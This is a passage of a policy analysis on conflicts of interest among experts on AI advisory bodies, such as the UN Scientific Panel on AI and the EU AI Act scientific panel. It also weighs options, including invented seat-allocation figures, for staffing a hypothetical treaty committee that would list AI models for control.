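The UN General Assembly resolution requires every candidate to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality. Members must keep their disclosures up to date. An earlier draft, United Nations (2025), only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The resolution omits those three words, so it is less clear that a member must report a tie that only looks like a conflict.

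The resolution does not specify who judges a disclosure, what happens to a member with a conflict, or whether the public may see the forms. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed procedures and settled for a vague text. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules. In comparable bodies on climate and biodiversity, all member states decide these rules together.

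Kahl writes that the selection process included assessing each candidate's declaration, with recusal or other measures where necessary. The POPRC deals with conflicts only later, in closed sessions after members have their seats.

However, recusal is harder to apply to a general report. A POPRC member who has advised one manufacturer can sit out the discussion of one chemical and still vote on the others. A Google DeepMind employee on the UN Panel has an interest in much of what the report covers, from the reliability of safety tests to market concentration, so full recusal would leave her little to work on.

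The report does not show who wrote which part, so readers cannot tell whether company members softened a passage on developers' safety tests or supplied the details that made it accurate. It presents a "broad consensus" and says that members need not endorse every point. It does include blunt statements about company control over evidence, so the presence of company members evidently did not keep such criticism out.

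Members may also speak in public about the subjects they assess. At a UN event on 21 September 2026, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. She was answering a question about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who do not work for AI companies, also called for a calmer debate there, so her answer may not reflect her employer's interest.

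Company executives have a more direct role in another new UN body, the AI for Good Global Commission. The ITU convened the commission, which planned its first meeting for July 2026. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs it with Rwanda's president, and Amazon's chief executive is a member. The commission does not claim to be an independent scientific body, so executives can represent their companies openly. But Salesforce has a person on both the commission and the scientific Panel, and the ITU helped review candidates for the Panel.

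### Criticism of the Panel's independence

The Panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, almost four months after its first meeting, and a fuller one is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it did not establish that the Panel was independent. They objected that nobody outside the Panel could check its independence, but did not claim that companies had captured it.

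The report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth. This meets the resolution's requirement that voluntary contributions be public. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind help. It also leaves out members' individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing all of this and adding a standing committee to handle conflicts of interest and order recusals.

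Tucker and colleagues' own article shows how common such ties are. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both ties are disclosed at the end of the article.

Tucker and colleagues' second criticism is that the Panel warns that developers test their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them without explaining how it corrects for this. They mention benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the tasks AI can complete are getting longer.

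The criticism is stronger for some sources than for others. Epoch AI supplied the data for the report's benchmark chart, and METR produces the best-known estimates of task length. Neither is a developer, though both have depended on developers, as described above. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile post on a personal blog, gives a clearer example. It traces the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to three web pages. Anthropic wrote two, and the third came from Mozilla, a software organisation taking part in Anthropic's security programme for the model.

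The claims may be true, and in the first weeks after a model's release there may be nothing better to cite. In that case the report could have marked them as the developer's own results. IARC solves a similar problem by relying on publicly available evidence, but that rule would not help here, because a company can publish a flattering account of its model without the data behind it.

The Panel's report includes a statement on independence. Members, as UN experts on mission, have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN's rules of conduct apply to them. The United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the Panel's findings do not need UN approval. These safeguards deal with orders, but a member who owns shares in a developer has a financial interest in its success even without receiving any.

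The secretariat has also drawn criticism. According to Oweke, governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it alone when they were negotiating. The office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from several other UN bodies. Editors who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, which gives members some protection. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation because the office has its own policy mandate.

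The dispute continued in September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. In its investigation, Byline Times had alleged close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Such ties pass through a third party. Suppose a foundation funds a professor's research centre and also holds a stake in an AI developer. The professor has never dealt with the developer, but her funder benefits if the company prospers. A form that covers only commercial entities, as the POPRC's does, could miss this connection. The UN's wording is broad enough to include it, provided the professor knows what else her funder owns. Published declarations would let other people identify the connection if she doesn't.

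### The EU panel's ban on current company ties

The European Union chose a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports enforcement of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought 60 experts and barred anyone employed by, or under contract to, a provider of an AI system or general-purpose model, both when they apply and throughout the two-year term. The five UN Panel members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank would presumably be ineligible.

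This panel also comes closest to a listing committee. It advises the Commission's AI Office on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, a classification that gives their developers extra legal duties. It can also alert the office to a risk on its own initiative. The Commission keeps a public list of these models, but the list is based on EU law, not a treaty, and officials decide which models to classify.

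Applicants declare their interests on a form that covers the past five years, one year more than the POPRC's and WHO's forms. They must list jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, legal work, seats on decision-making bodies and research support, including support for their institution. They must also report relevant circumstances of their partner, children and parents. A conflict includes any interest that people might reasonably see as compromising the expert. The Commission publishes the declarations and CVs of those it appoints, which makes it more open than any of the three treaty committees.

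The ban covers only current ties, so a researcher could leave a frontier developer and apply a few days later, as long as she declared the job. Read literally, the ban on contracts is too broad, because it would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot, which the Commission cannot have meant. It might also exclude an independent tester who has signed an agreement with a developer to examine an unreleased model, although she would be among the best-informed candidates. A university that releases a model for public use may count as a provider, which would make its professors employees of a provider.

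Nationality rules limit the choice further. At least four-fifths of the members should come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves at most 12 places for people from other countries. Each of those European countries should have one to three members if suitable candidates exist. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so relatively few of their former employees are likely to meet the nationality rule. Bengio is a member, according to Kahl.

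The AI Office and the Commission's research service run the secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts of interest and, with the chair, picks the members who draft each opinion. The implementing regulation (European Commission, 2025) also lets the AI Office dismiss an expert who fails to keep her declaration up to date. So the office that receives the panel's advice has considerable control over who writes it. Unlike the treaty committees, the Commission pays the experts who draft, which makes it easier for someone without a generous employer to do the work.

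The panel may hold hearings with outside stakeholders, so a developer can explain its model without having an employee on the panel. The panel must publish the conclusions.

### Can conflicts be managed?

The AI Act requires the Commission to actively manage potential conflicts of interest on the panel. ICCL told the Commission in a 2024 letter that this would be impossible, because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, saying that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

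The letter's best argument is that if the panel is not objectively impartial, a company could go to court to overturn a decision based on its advice. ICCL cites a March 2024 case in which a drug company successfully challenged the Commission on this ground. A developer could therefore benefit from an expert's conflict of interest even if the expert had ties to a competitor or had argued for strict controls.

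ICCL is less convincing on whether enough unconflicted experts exist. It quoted an American official who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", then assured the Commission that finding an excellent and impartial panel would not be difficult. Both claims could be true only if Europe differs greatly from the United States or the panel needs very few people, but the Commission wanted 60. As a fallback, ICCL suggested placing conflicted experts on the AI Act's separate advisory forum. Later that year, ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) repeated that the panel should avoid any appearance of conflict.

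The Commission's rules bar current company jobs and contracts and manage all other ties through disclosure. The FDA voting studies give this compromise some support, since they suggest that a close tie to one company matters more than scattered past work. But those studies cover drugs, and they include no close parallel to an expert who worked at one of the few frontier AI developers five years ago and holds shares that have since multiplied in value. The EU form does at least include a question about current investments.

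### Company reviewers and a powerful chair

The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after its 2023 AI safety summit, relies more on one person. Bengio chaired it and had authority over its scope and the selection of writers and senior advisers, according to Kahl. A panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU advises the chair on the content, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Its members in 2025 included Canada's chief science adviser and a Brazilian professor of computer science.

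Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the first full edition of the AI report, published in January 2025. A reviewer from a developer can point out errors in the description of its tests, but the writers decide whether to change it. WHO offers a similar opportunity to a drug company that has supplied data for a critical review, except that the AI report doesn't lead to a decision on any company's product.

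With a single chair, independence depends heavily on that person's ties. Bengio is a university professor who founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and co-chairs the UN Panel. In 2025 British officials announced plans to pay Mila, a research institute he founded in Quebec, £720,000 to employ staff for the report. They did not invite other bids. Kahl accepts the practical reason, that the staff had to answer to the chair, and alleges no wrongdoing. The government confirmed that it had assessed conflicts of interest but did not publish the assessment.

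Bengio was also on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, which awarded LawZero up to £697,756. When asked about this in the House of Lords, the government replied that the board plays no part in choosing projects, but it did not answer the question about declarations and recusals. Each institution may have handled its own part properly, but they can all miss a conflict that arises from the combination of roles.

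These overlaps also suggest that governments keep appointing the same scientist because few others of his standing work outside the frontier developers. An AI committee that excluded company employees would probably turn to him and a few others too, which would give their views great weight in several supposedly separate bodies.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The SAB's working group on AI is the only one of these bodies within a treaty organisation. It studies what AI means for the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance whether AI could make dangerous chemicals easier to design or help inspectors detect them. Its chair in 2025 was Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, whose employer, Accenture, helps other companies adopt AI.

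Neither the group nor the full board can add an AI system to the treaty's annex, which contains only chemicals. An interest in selling AI services therefore matters less than it would on a committee that could restrict them. It could become relevant if the group recommended that governments limit access to chemical design software. The chair would then have to disclose any work for a company that makes such software to the Director-General, but not to the other members of the group.

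## How an AI review committee could be composed

No treaty has a committee that recommends AI items for control, so any account of who would sit on one is hypothetical. Its membership would depend largely on what the treaty listed. One detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs above 10²² would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list.

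A pesticide maker wants its product kept off the Stockholm Convention's list of restricted chemicals, but an AI developer would want its training method put on a list of approved methods. A committee member who worked for that developer could help it by voting to approve the method, and a member from a rival could hurt it by asking for another year of study.

Under the draft, a technical body would maintain the list, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. A similar draft, *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the same danger, would let all the parties revise the treaty's annexes on the advice of a 15-member council of states. Neither draft includes a committee of outside scientists among the treaty's organs, and the articles creating those organs have no rule on company ties. Both would let the head of the technical staff change a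 computing threshold at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. A scientific committee could review the change in that time only if its members could meet at short notice.

Suppose governments instead wanted a 31-seat committee like the POPRC. It would assess proposals to list a type of model or a training method, and it would recommend listings by a two-thirds vote if members could not reach consensus. A meeting of states would then decide. Governments could fill the seats in at least four ways.

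### Members designated by governments

Governments could designate the experts, as they do for the POPRC. The committee would gain people who know whether their countries could enforce a control. Some might come from national AI institutes that have tested models before release. The American institute employs Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, and the British one has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, names such institutes only in the UK, the US, Japan, the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. Many other governments would probably send an official from a digital ministry.

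The obvious risk is capture by the government that designates the member. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the American institute. Transformer reports that people attributed the move partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally. The centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

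These events concern a national agency, not a treaty committee, but the agency's staff would be natural American nominees to such a committee, and they would know how quickly Burns lost his job.

Outsiders could check the voting record for signs of capture. A member might be strict with foreign developers but lenient with one from their own country, or a successor might repeat their predecessor's position word for word, much as India's new member did over endosulfan. A government might also replace its expert soon after a vote it disliked.

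A treaty could limit governments' choice of committee members by requiring them to choose from a list drawn up by scientists. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a US precedent, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help with the nominations. Such a list might be less independent in countries where the academy itself depends on the government.

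Government designation also has political support. During the talks on the UN's AI Panel, the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, and richer countries strongly opposed this, according to Oweke. If a treaty left out government designation, some of the states whose participation is needed might not join.

### A pool of experts for each meeting

The treaty's secretariat could instead keep a large pool of experts and choose a new group for each proposal, as WHO does for the ECDD. It could pick security researchers for a model that attacks computer networks and biologists for one that designs viruses. It could also leave out people with ties to the model's developer and replace those whose knowledge was out of date.

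*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar system for checking confidential evidence behind papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Claims about biological weapons would go to an institute equipped to test them, and claims about hacking to a specialist evaluator. The conference would assign the reviewers so that developers could not choose the most lenient ones. A central panel would check a sample of the results to see whether some reviewers were stricter than others. A treaty committee with changing members would need a similar check, because two groups of members might treat nearly identical models differently.

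As with the ECDD, the weak point is that the office choosing the experts could favour some of them. Outsiders could detect this only if the secretariat published the whole pool of experts as well as the members of each group. They might then notice that the same few people attended every meeting, or that a critic was never invited back. Choosing some members by lot would make favouritism harder, but it might leave out the only expert who understood the model under review.

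### Seats open to company staff

The first argument for including company members is that they have knowledge a committee cannot get by requesting documents. A developer can hand over thousands of pages of test results, but the members have to recognize which results are odd and which tests are missing. Someone who trained a similar model last month might spot in minutes a problem that someone who left the industry four years ago might miss.

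Company staff would also know whether a control could work. If the committee listed a training method, too broad a definition could stop harmless research, while too narrow a definition would let developers avoid the control with a small change. Company staff are best able to predict that change because they would be the ones making it. They can also make stricter controls possible, as industry engineers on the ozone panels did by finding ways to replace a solvent.

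Not all company employees would defend their employers, either. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic that tests whether its safety methods fail. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent, and has said that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A rule against company staff would exclude him but might admit a professor who had never thought about the problem.

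Excluding company staff would not end company influence either, because developers could still lobby governments, brief members and fund their research. A known employee is also easier to monitor than an academic who depends on a developer's computers without disclosing it. Evidence from American drug committees gives some support to this view. Company ties mostly had small effects on votes, and members' expertise fell after Congress in effect excluded people with conflicts.

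The case for giving company staff a vote is serious, and its best arguments are about their knowledge. These arguments show that the committee needs company staff in its discussions, but a vote does not add to what an engineer knows. It could still help the committee indirectly, since a developer might release its best scientist to fill a voting seat but send a lobbyist to a hearing. However, the developer could also forbid that scientist to share what she knew. Oweke notes that some large technology firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

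The solvent engineers, however, worked for companies that used the product under review and did not depend on selling it. Their closest equivalents would be engineers at banks, hospitals and software firms that use AI models. These engineers would know which uses mattered and would usually have less to lose from a listing than developers' employees would. They would know less about how the models are trained, so they would provide only part of the expertise the committee needs.

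If developers captured the committee, it might set thresholds just above the size of its members' latest models. Some exemptions might seem written for one company's product. Company members might also disagree freely about each other's models but vote together against any rule that affected all their companies.

### Independent members with company advisers

Under the fourth arrangement, people without company ties would vote and company specialists would advise them, as at IARC. Three groups of researchers have proposed versions of this for other AI bodies.

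*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. Former employees could serve, but people with substantial consulting income from companies could not. The committee would meet at least three times a year with an industry council whose members come from large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI. Working groups of 15 to 20 people would draft detailed reports, and up to three people in each group could have ties to industry or civil society.

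Three people in a group of 15 could not win a vote, but Morse and colleagues want the working groups to decide by consensus, so even one could hold up a text. That might be acceptable for a general report, which can include every credible view. But a listing committee has to say yes or no, and one company expert could delay the draft that everything else depends on.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven members from universities, government institutes and outside evaluators. Academics would need to have had no funding from a frontier developer for 24 months, and an evaluator could not get most of its money from one developer. Industry researchers could take part only as non-voting consultants, and only when no voting member had the necessary expertise. The panel would record what they contributed.

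The body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would also have five to seven members, including one from a sector that uses AI, and no seat for any laboratory or investment fund under review. It would judge whether companies had adequately explained who can stop a dangerous project, so it would need less technical knowledge than a listing committee.

Advisers without votes could still capture a committee that didn't understand the subject. Its conclusions might closely follow the advisers' wording, or its members might be unable to explain a threshold without asking an adviser. As a precaution, the committee could put the same written question separately to specialists from two rival developers and to a former employee. Their agreement would be reassuring on most points, but not on a rule that both developers wanted to avoid.

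The committee could also ask outsiders to review its advice. RAND, an American research organisation, did something similar for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), whose authors had declared conflicts of interest. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organisations affected. RAND gave them the full declarations beforehand and asked whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors' interests. Reviewers of an AI listing would need enough technical knowledge to notice a subtle omission, and few people with that knowledge have no ties to the industry.

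### An invented example with 120 nominees

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 120 people are nominated for the 31 seats. Fifty work for developers. Thirty are academics, 18 of whom have had company ties in the past four years. The other 40 work for governments or public institutes, and ten of them left a developer in that period.

Barring current company staff leaves 70 nominees. Barring everyone with a tie in the past four years removes another 28, leaving 42 nominees for 31 seats. If the committee used the POPRC's regional quotas, those 42 would fill only 25 seats. Four African seats and two Latin American ones would stay empty, while 13 eligible Western nominees and four from Asia and the Pacific would go without seats.

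The table shows what happens under looser rules, assuming that a two-year period would readmit half of the 28 people with recent ties. Another assumption is that most people with company ties come from Asian and Western countries, where most of the leading developers are.

| Who may serve | Eligible | Africa (8 seats) | Asia-Pacific (8) | Eastern Europe (3) | Latin America (5) | Western (7) | Seats filled |
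|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company tie for four years | 42 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| No company tie for two years | 56 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 27 |
| Anyone except current company staff | 70 | 6 | 19 | 4 | 5 | 36 | 29 |
| Anyone | 120 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 6 | 69 | 30 |

Halving the cooling-off period fills two more seats. Once every other restriction is gone, admitting all 50 company employees fills only one more seat. On these assumptions, governments would do better to find four more African and two more Latin American experts without company ties.

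The real shortage of experts might follow a similar regional pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 29 countries with nominees on its advisory panel, of which only three are African and three Latin American. Those numbers partly depend on which countries the organisers approached, so they don't prove that experts are scarce in those regions. Governments could also lower the quotas, but the countries that lost seats might then see little reason to accept the committee's advice.

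A shorter cooling-off period would add more to the committee's knowledge than to its size. Nobody in the pool of 42 has worked for a developer in the past four years. The two-year rule might bring in several people who have, but their friendships at the company and their shares in it would also be more recent.

The strict rule would also raise the share of government and institute staff from a third of the 120 nominees to 71 per cent of those who remain (30 of 42). A rule written to keep companies out would therefore give governments much more influence, including governments that want their own developers to win.

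Adding non-voting specialists would not change any of the figures in the table. The committee could keep its 25 independent members and invite, say, six of the 50 company employees to advise on a particular model. This would give it current knowledge without giving developers a vote, but it would not fill the six empty seats.

### When company members could block a vote

With 30 seats filled, as in the last row of the table, blocking a listing would take 11 votes, the same as on the full POPRC. If company staff held seats in each region in proportion to their share of its nominees, they would have about nine. Nine members could not block a listing if all 30 voted, but they could if four of the others stayed away or abstained, because only 26 votes would then count.

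Regional quotas limit the number of company staff in this example because few nominees from outside Asia and the West work for developers. But the quotas alone would not stop Asian and Western governments from filling their combined 15 seats with company staff, which would be more than enough to block any recommendation.

A cap on company members would deal with this more reliably. It should be well below a third, because ten company members out of 30 could block a recommendation if one other member was absent. Five could do so only if at least 16 of the others didn't vote. A cap of five would roughly match the share of company employees on the UN's AI Panel. Even with a cap, a single member could still delay a consensus.

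Blocking would also require rivals to vote together. They might well do so on a training method they all used, but their interests could conflict over one developer's model. The committee could require company members to sit out any case that affected their employer or a competitor, as the POPRC's rules on competing products would suggest. But nearly every frontier developer competes with every other, so all nine company members would have to sit out most cases. They would in practice be non-voting specialists, and the committee might as well give their seats to people who could vote.

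### Shares and job offers

The chemical committees' forms would reveal many AI conflicts of interest, but they are better suited to past consultancies than to shares whose value depends on a developer's next model. Frontier developers often pay researchers partly in equity, some of it unvested, meaning that the researcher receives it only after staying for a set time. Someone on leave from a developer to serve on the committee might have shares that vest after she returns. The POPRC's form covers shares a member holds, and a careful member would also report unvested shares, but an AI committee's form should cover them explicitly.

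It should also ask how much they are worth. Suppose a former employee still owns shares worth US$2 million, and a listing would cut their value by a tenth. She would lose US$200,000, far more than most experts earn from a day's consulting. A four-year cooling-off period would not remove this conflict of interest, because she would still own the shares.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of developers, points out that former employees of private companies can find it hard to sell their shares at short notice. It also says that many frontier AI experts hold such shares, so excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, it would bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require other participants to disclose theirs. Recent employees could take on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

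For a listing committee, this would mean nobody who directly owned shares in an affected developer could vote or draft. A blind trust would not help much if the shares couldn't be sold, since the owner would know what the trust held. Ordinary index funds are a smaller worry, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would require recusal only for holdings beyond standard index exposure.

Future jobs are harder to handle. The POPRC's form covers job negotiations already under way, but not a member's hope that a developer will hire her when her term ends. A treaty could require members to report every approach from a developer and forbid them to join one for a year or two after their term ends. During the ban, a young researcher would lose a large salary and some of her technical skill. Governments would probably have to pay members during this period to get good candidates to accept the ban.

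### Computing time and early access

Cloud credits give a professor free or discounted time on a company's computers. She may receive no money, but without the credits she might have to stop her experiments. WHO's form would cover all but small credits as non-monetary support, if she recognised them as such. Early access to an unreleased model is harder to value, and losing it could harm her career more than losing a modest grant.

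*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that authors vary in whether they report past funding, special access to data or collaboration with companies. An AI committee's declaration form should therefore ask specifically about computing credits and their market price, model access and co-written papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and require recusal if, in the past five years, a member had written a paper with the people under review. Because AI papers can have dozens of authors, this rule might exclude members who had hardly spoken to the people under review.

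### Rival developers and national champions

A committee member with ties to one AI developer might be too strict with its rivals, because listing one developer's training method could help the others, whereas a ban on a chemical hurts all of its makers. On the American drug committees, members with ties to a competitor were slightly more likely to favour a drug, which gives little support to this concern. But makers of competing drugs can sell their products alongside each other, while the few frontier developers may see themselves as competing for a permanent lead.

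Rivalry between companies also limits what company members could learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that sharing auditors between AI companies can raise concerns about information leaking from one to another. A developer would have even more reason to withhold its training records from a committee that included a competitor's engineer. Giving seats to company staff could therefore reduce the confidential information the committee receives.

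Governments also have interests in the AI race. The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*, a Reuters story from July 2026, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that two cabinet members had discussed different ways to hold shares in AI companies, but that no decision had followed. If such a deal happened, an American official on the committee would work for a part-owner of a company the committee judged. The POPRC's form might not reveal this conflict, just as it might not have revealed the Indian government's endosulfan factory.

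Officials may also have their own investments. According to ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, 380 of President Trump's political appointees or their spouses have financial ties to Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. This does not show that the investments changed a decision, but a rule that treated government employees as automatically independent would overlook these investments.

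Excluding members from every country with a major developer would remove much of the expertise and probably drive away the United States and China, each of which could veto a decision anyway under the draft by Scher and colleagues. A more realistic rule would require governments to declare shares, subsidies and large contracts, and would bar members from drafting assessments of developers from their own countries. Those members could still vote, and the declarations would let others see whose interests their votes might serve.

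### Secure access to models

The committee would have less need for company members if it could examine models itself. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, besides deep access to the model, testers may need incident reports and interviews with staff. They would work in a secure environment where the developer could not watch or influence the tests. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it withheld.

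Scher and colleagues would make access a treaty obligation. Before any training run above the lower threshold, a government would have to show the technical body all the training code and data, though inspectors could not take copies away. A committee that relied on voluntary access could not expect to see this much.

The main drawback is the risk of leaks. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or help a hostile state, and giving 31 people from 31 countries access would create many chances to steal one. Export controls may also bar some foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Secure computing methods might reduce the danger, but Anthropic and the British institute have tried one of them only on small systems not in commercial use.

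The committee could give full access to a small technical staff, who would report to the members. That would be safer, but members would depend on a summary they could not check. The review would also take time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel work per submission for papers at one conference, and a decision to control a model would surely need more.

### Paid full-time posts

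Full-time salaries would let AI experts serve without an employer's support and give up consulting. They might also attract people willing to leave jobs at AI developers. Working full-time, members could keep up with a field that changes too quickly for a committee that meets twice a year.

If each full-time member cost US$300,000 a year, an invented figure, a committee of 31 would cost US$9.3 million a year before travel, staff or computing. A committee of seven would cost US$2.1 million but could not represent the regions as the POPRC does. Even the higher sum is small compared with what developers spend, and deciding who would pay it is a harder problem than its size.

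Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that members serve three-year terms and that only a majority of their fellow members could remove them. A levy on laboratories and large investors would go into a common fund, with no contributor supplying more than 20 per cent. This cap requires at least five contributors, and if there were only five and one withdrew, the others could not make up the difference without breaking the rule. Government contributions would avoid this weakness but let the largest payers apply pressure.

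Full-time work would also create a conflict of interest. A member who had given up her university post would need another job after three years, and AI developers would be among the most likely employers. Longer terms would reduce that pressure, but her technical knowledge would become more outdated each year.

### Published declarations

Publishing members' declarations of interest would have much smaller drawbacks. Outsiders might want to see them because published work does not always disclose company ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a well-known article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms. Readers who knew only their university posts could have taken them for independent academics.

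ProPublica could count Nvidia investors because American officials have to file public forms, but those forms give amounts only in broad ranges. When Save Our Parks, a campaign group, used Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's form to estimate his AI investments, it could only put their value between US$18.1 million and US$64.4 million. An AI committee's form would need narrower ranges.

Publishing members' finances would mainly burden the members themselves. Some good candidates would refuse to do so, particularly if they also had to list a partner's investments. Publication could also help a foreign intelligence service find a member who had access to secret models and needed money. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the company, the type of tie and a value range, but keep debts, addresses and exact sums confidential.
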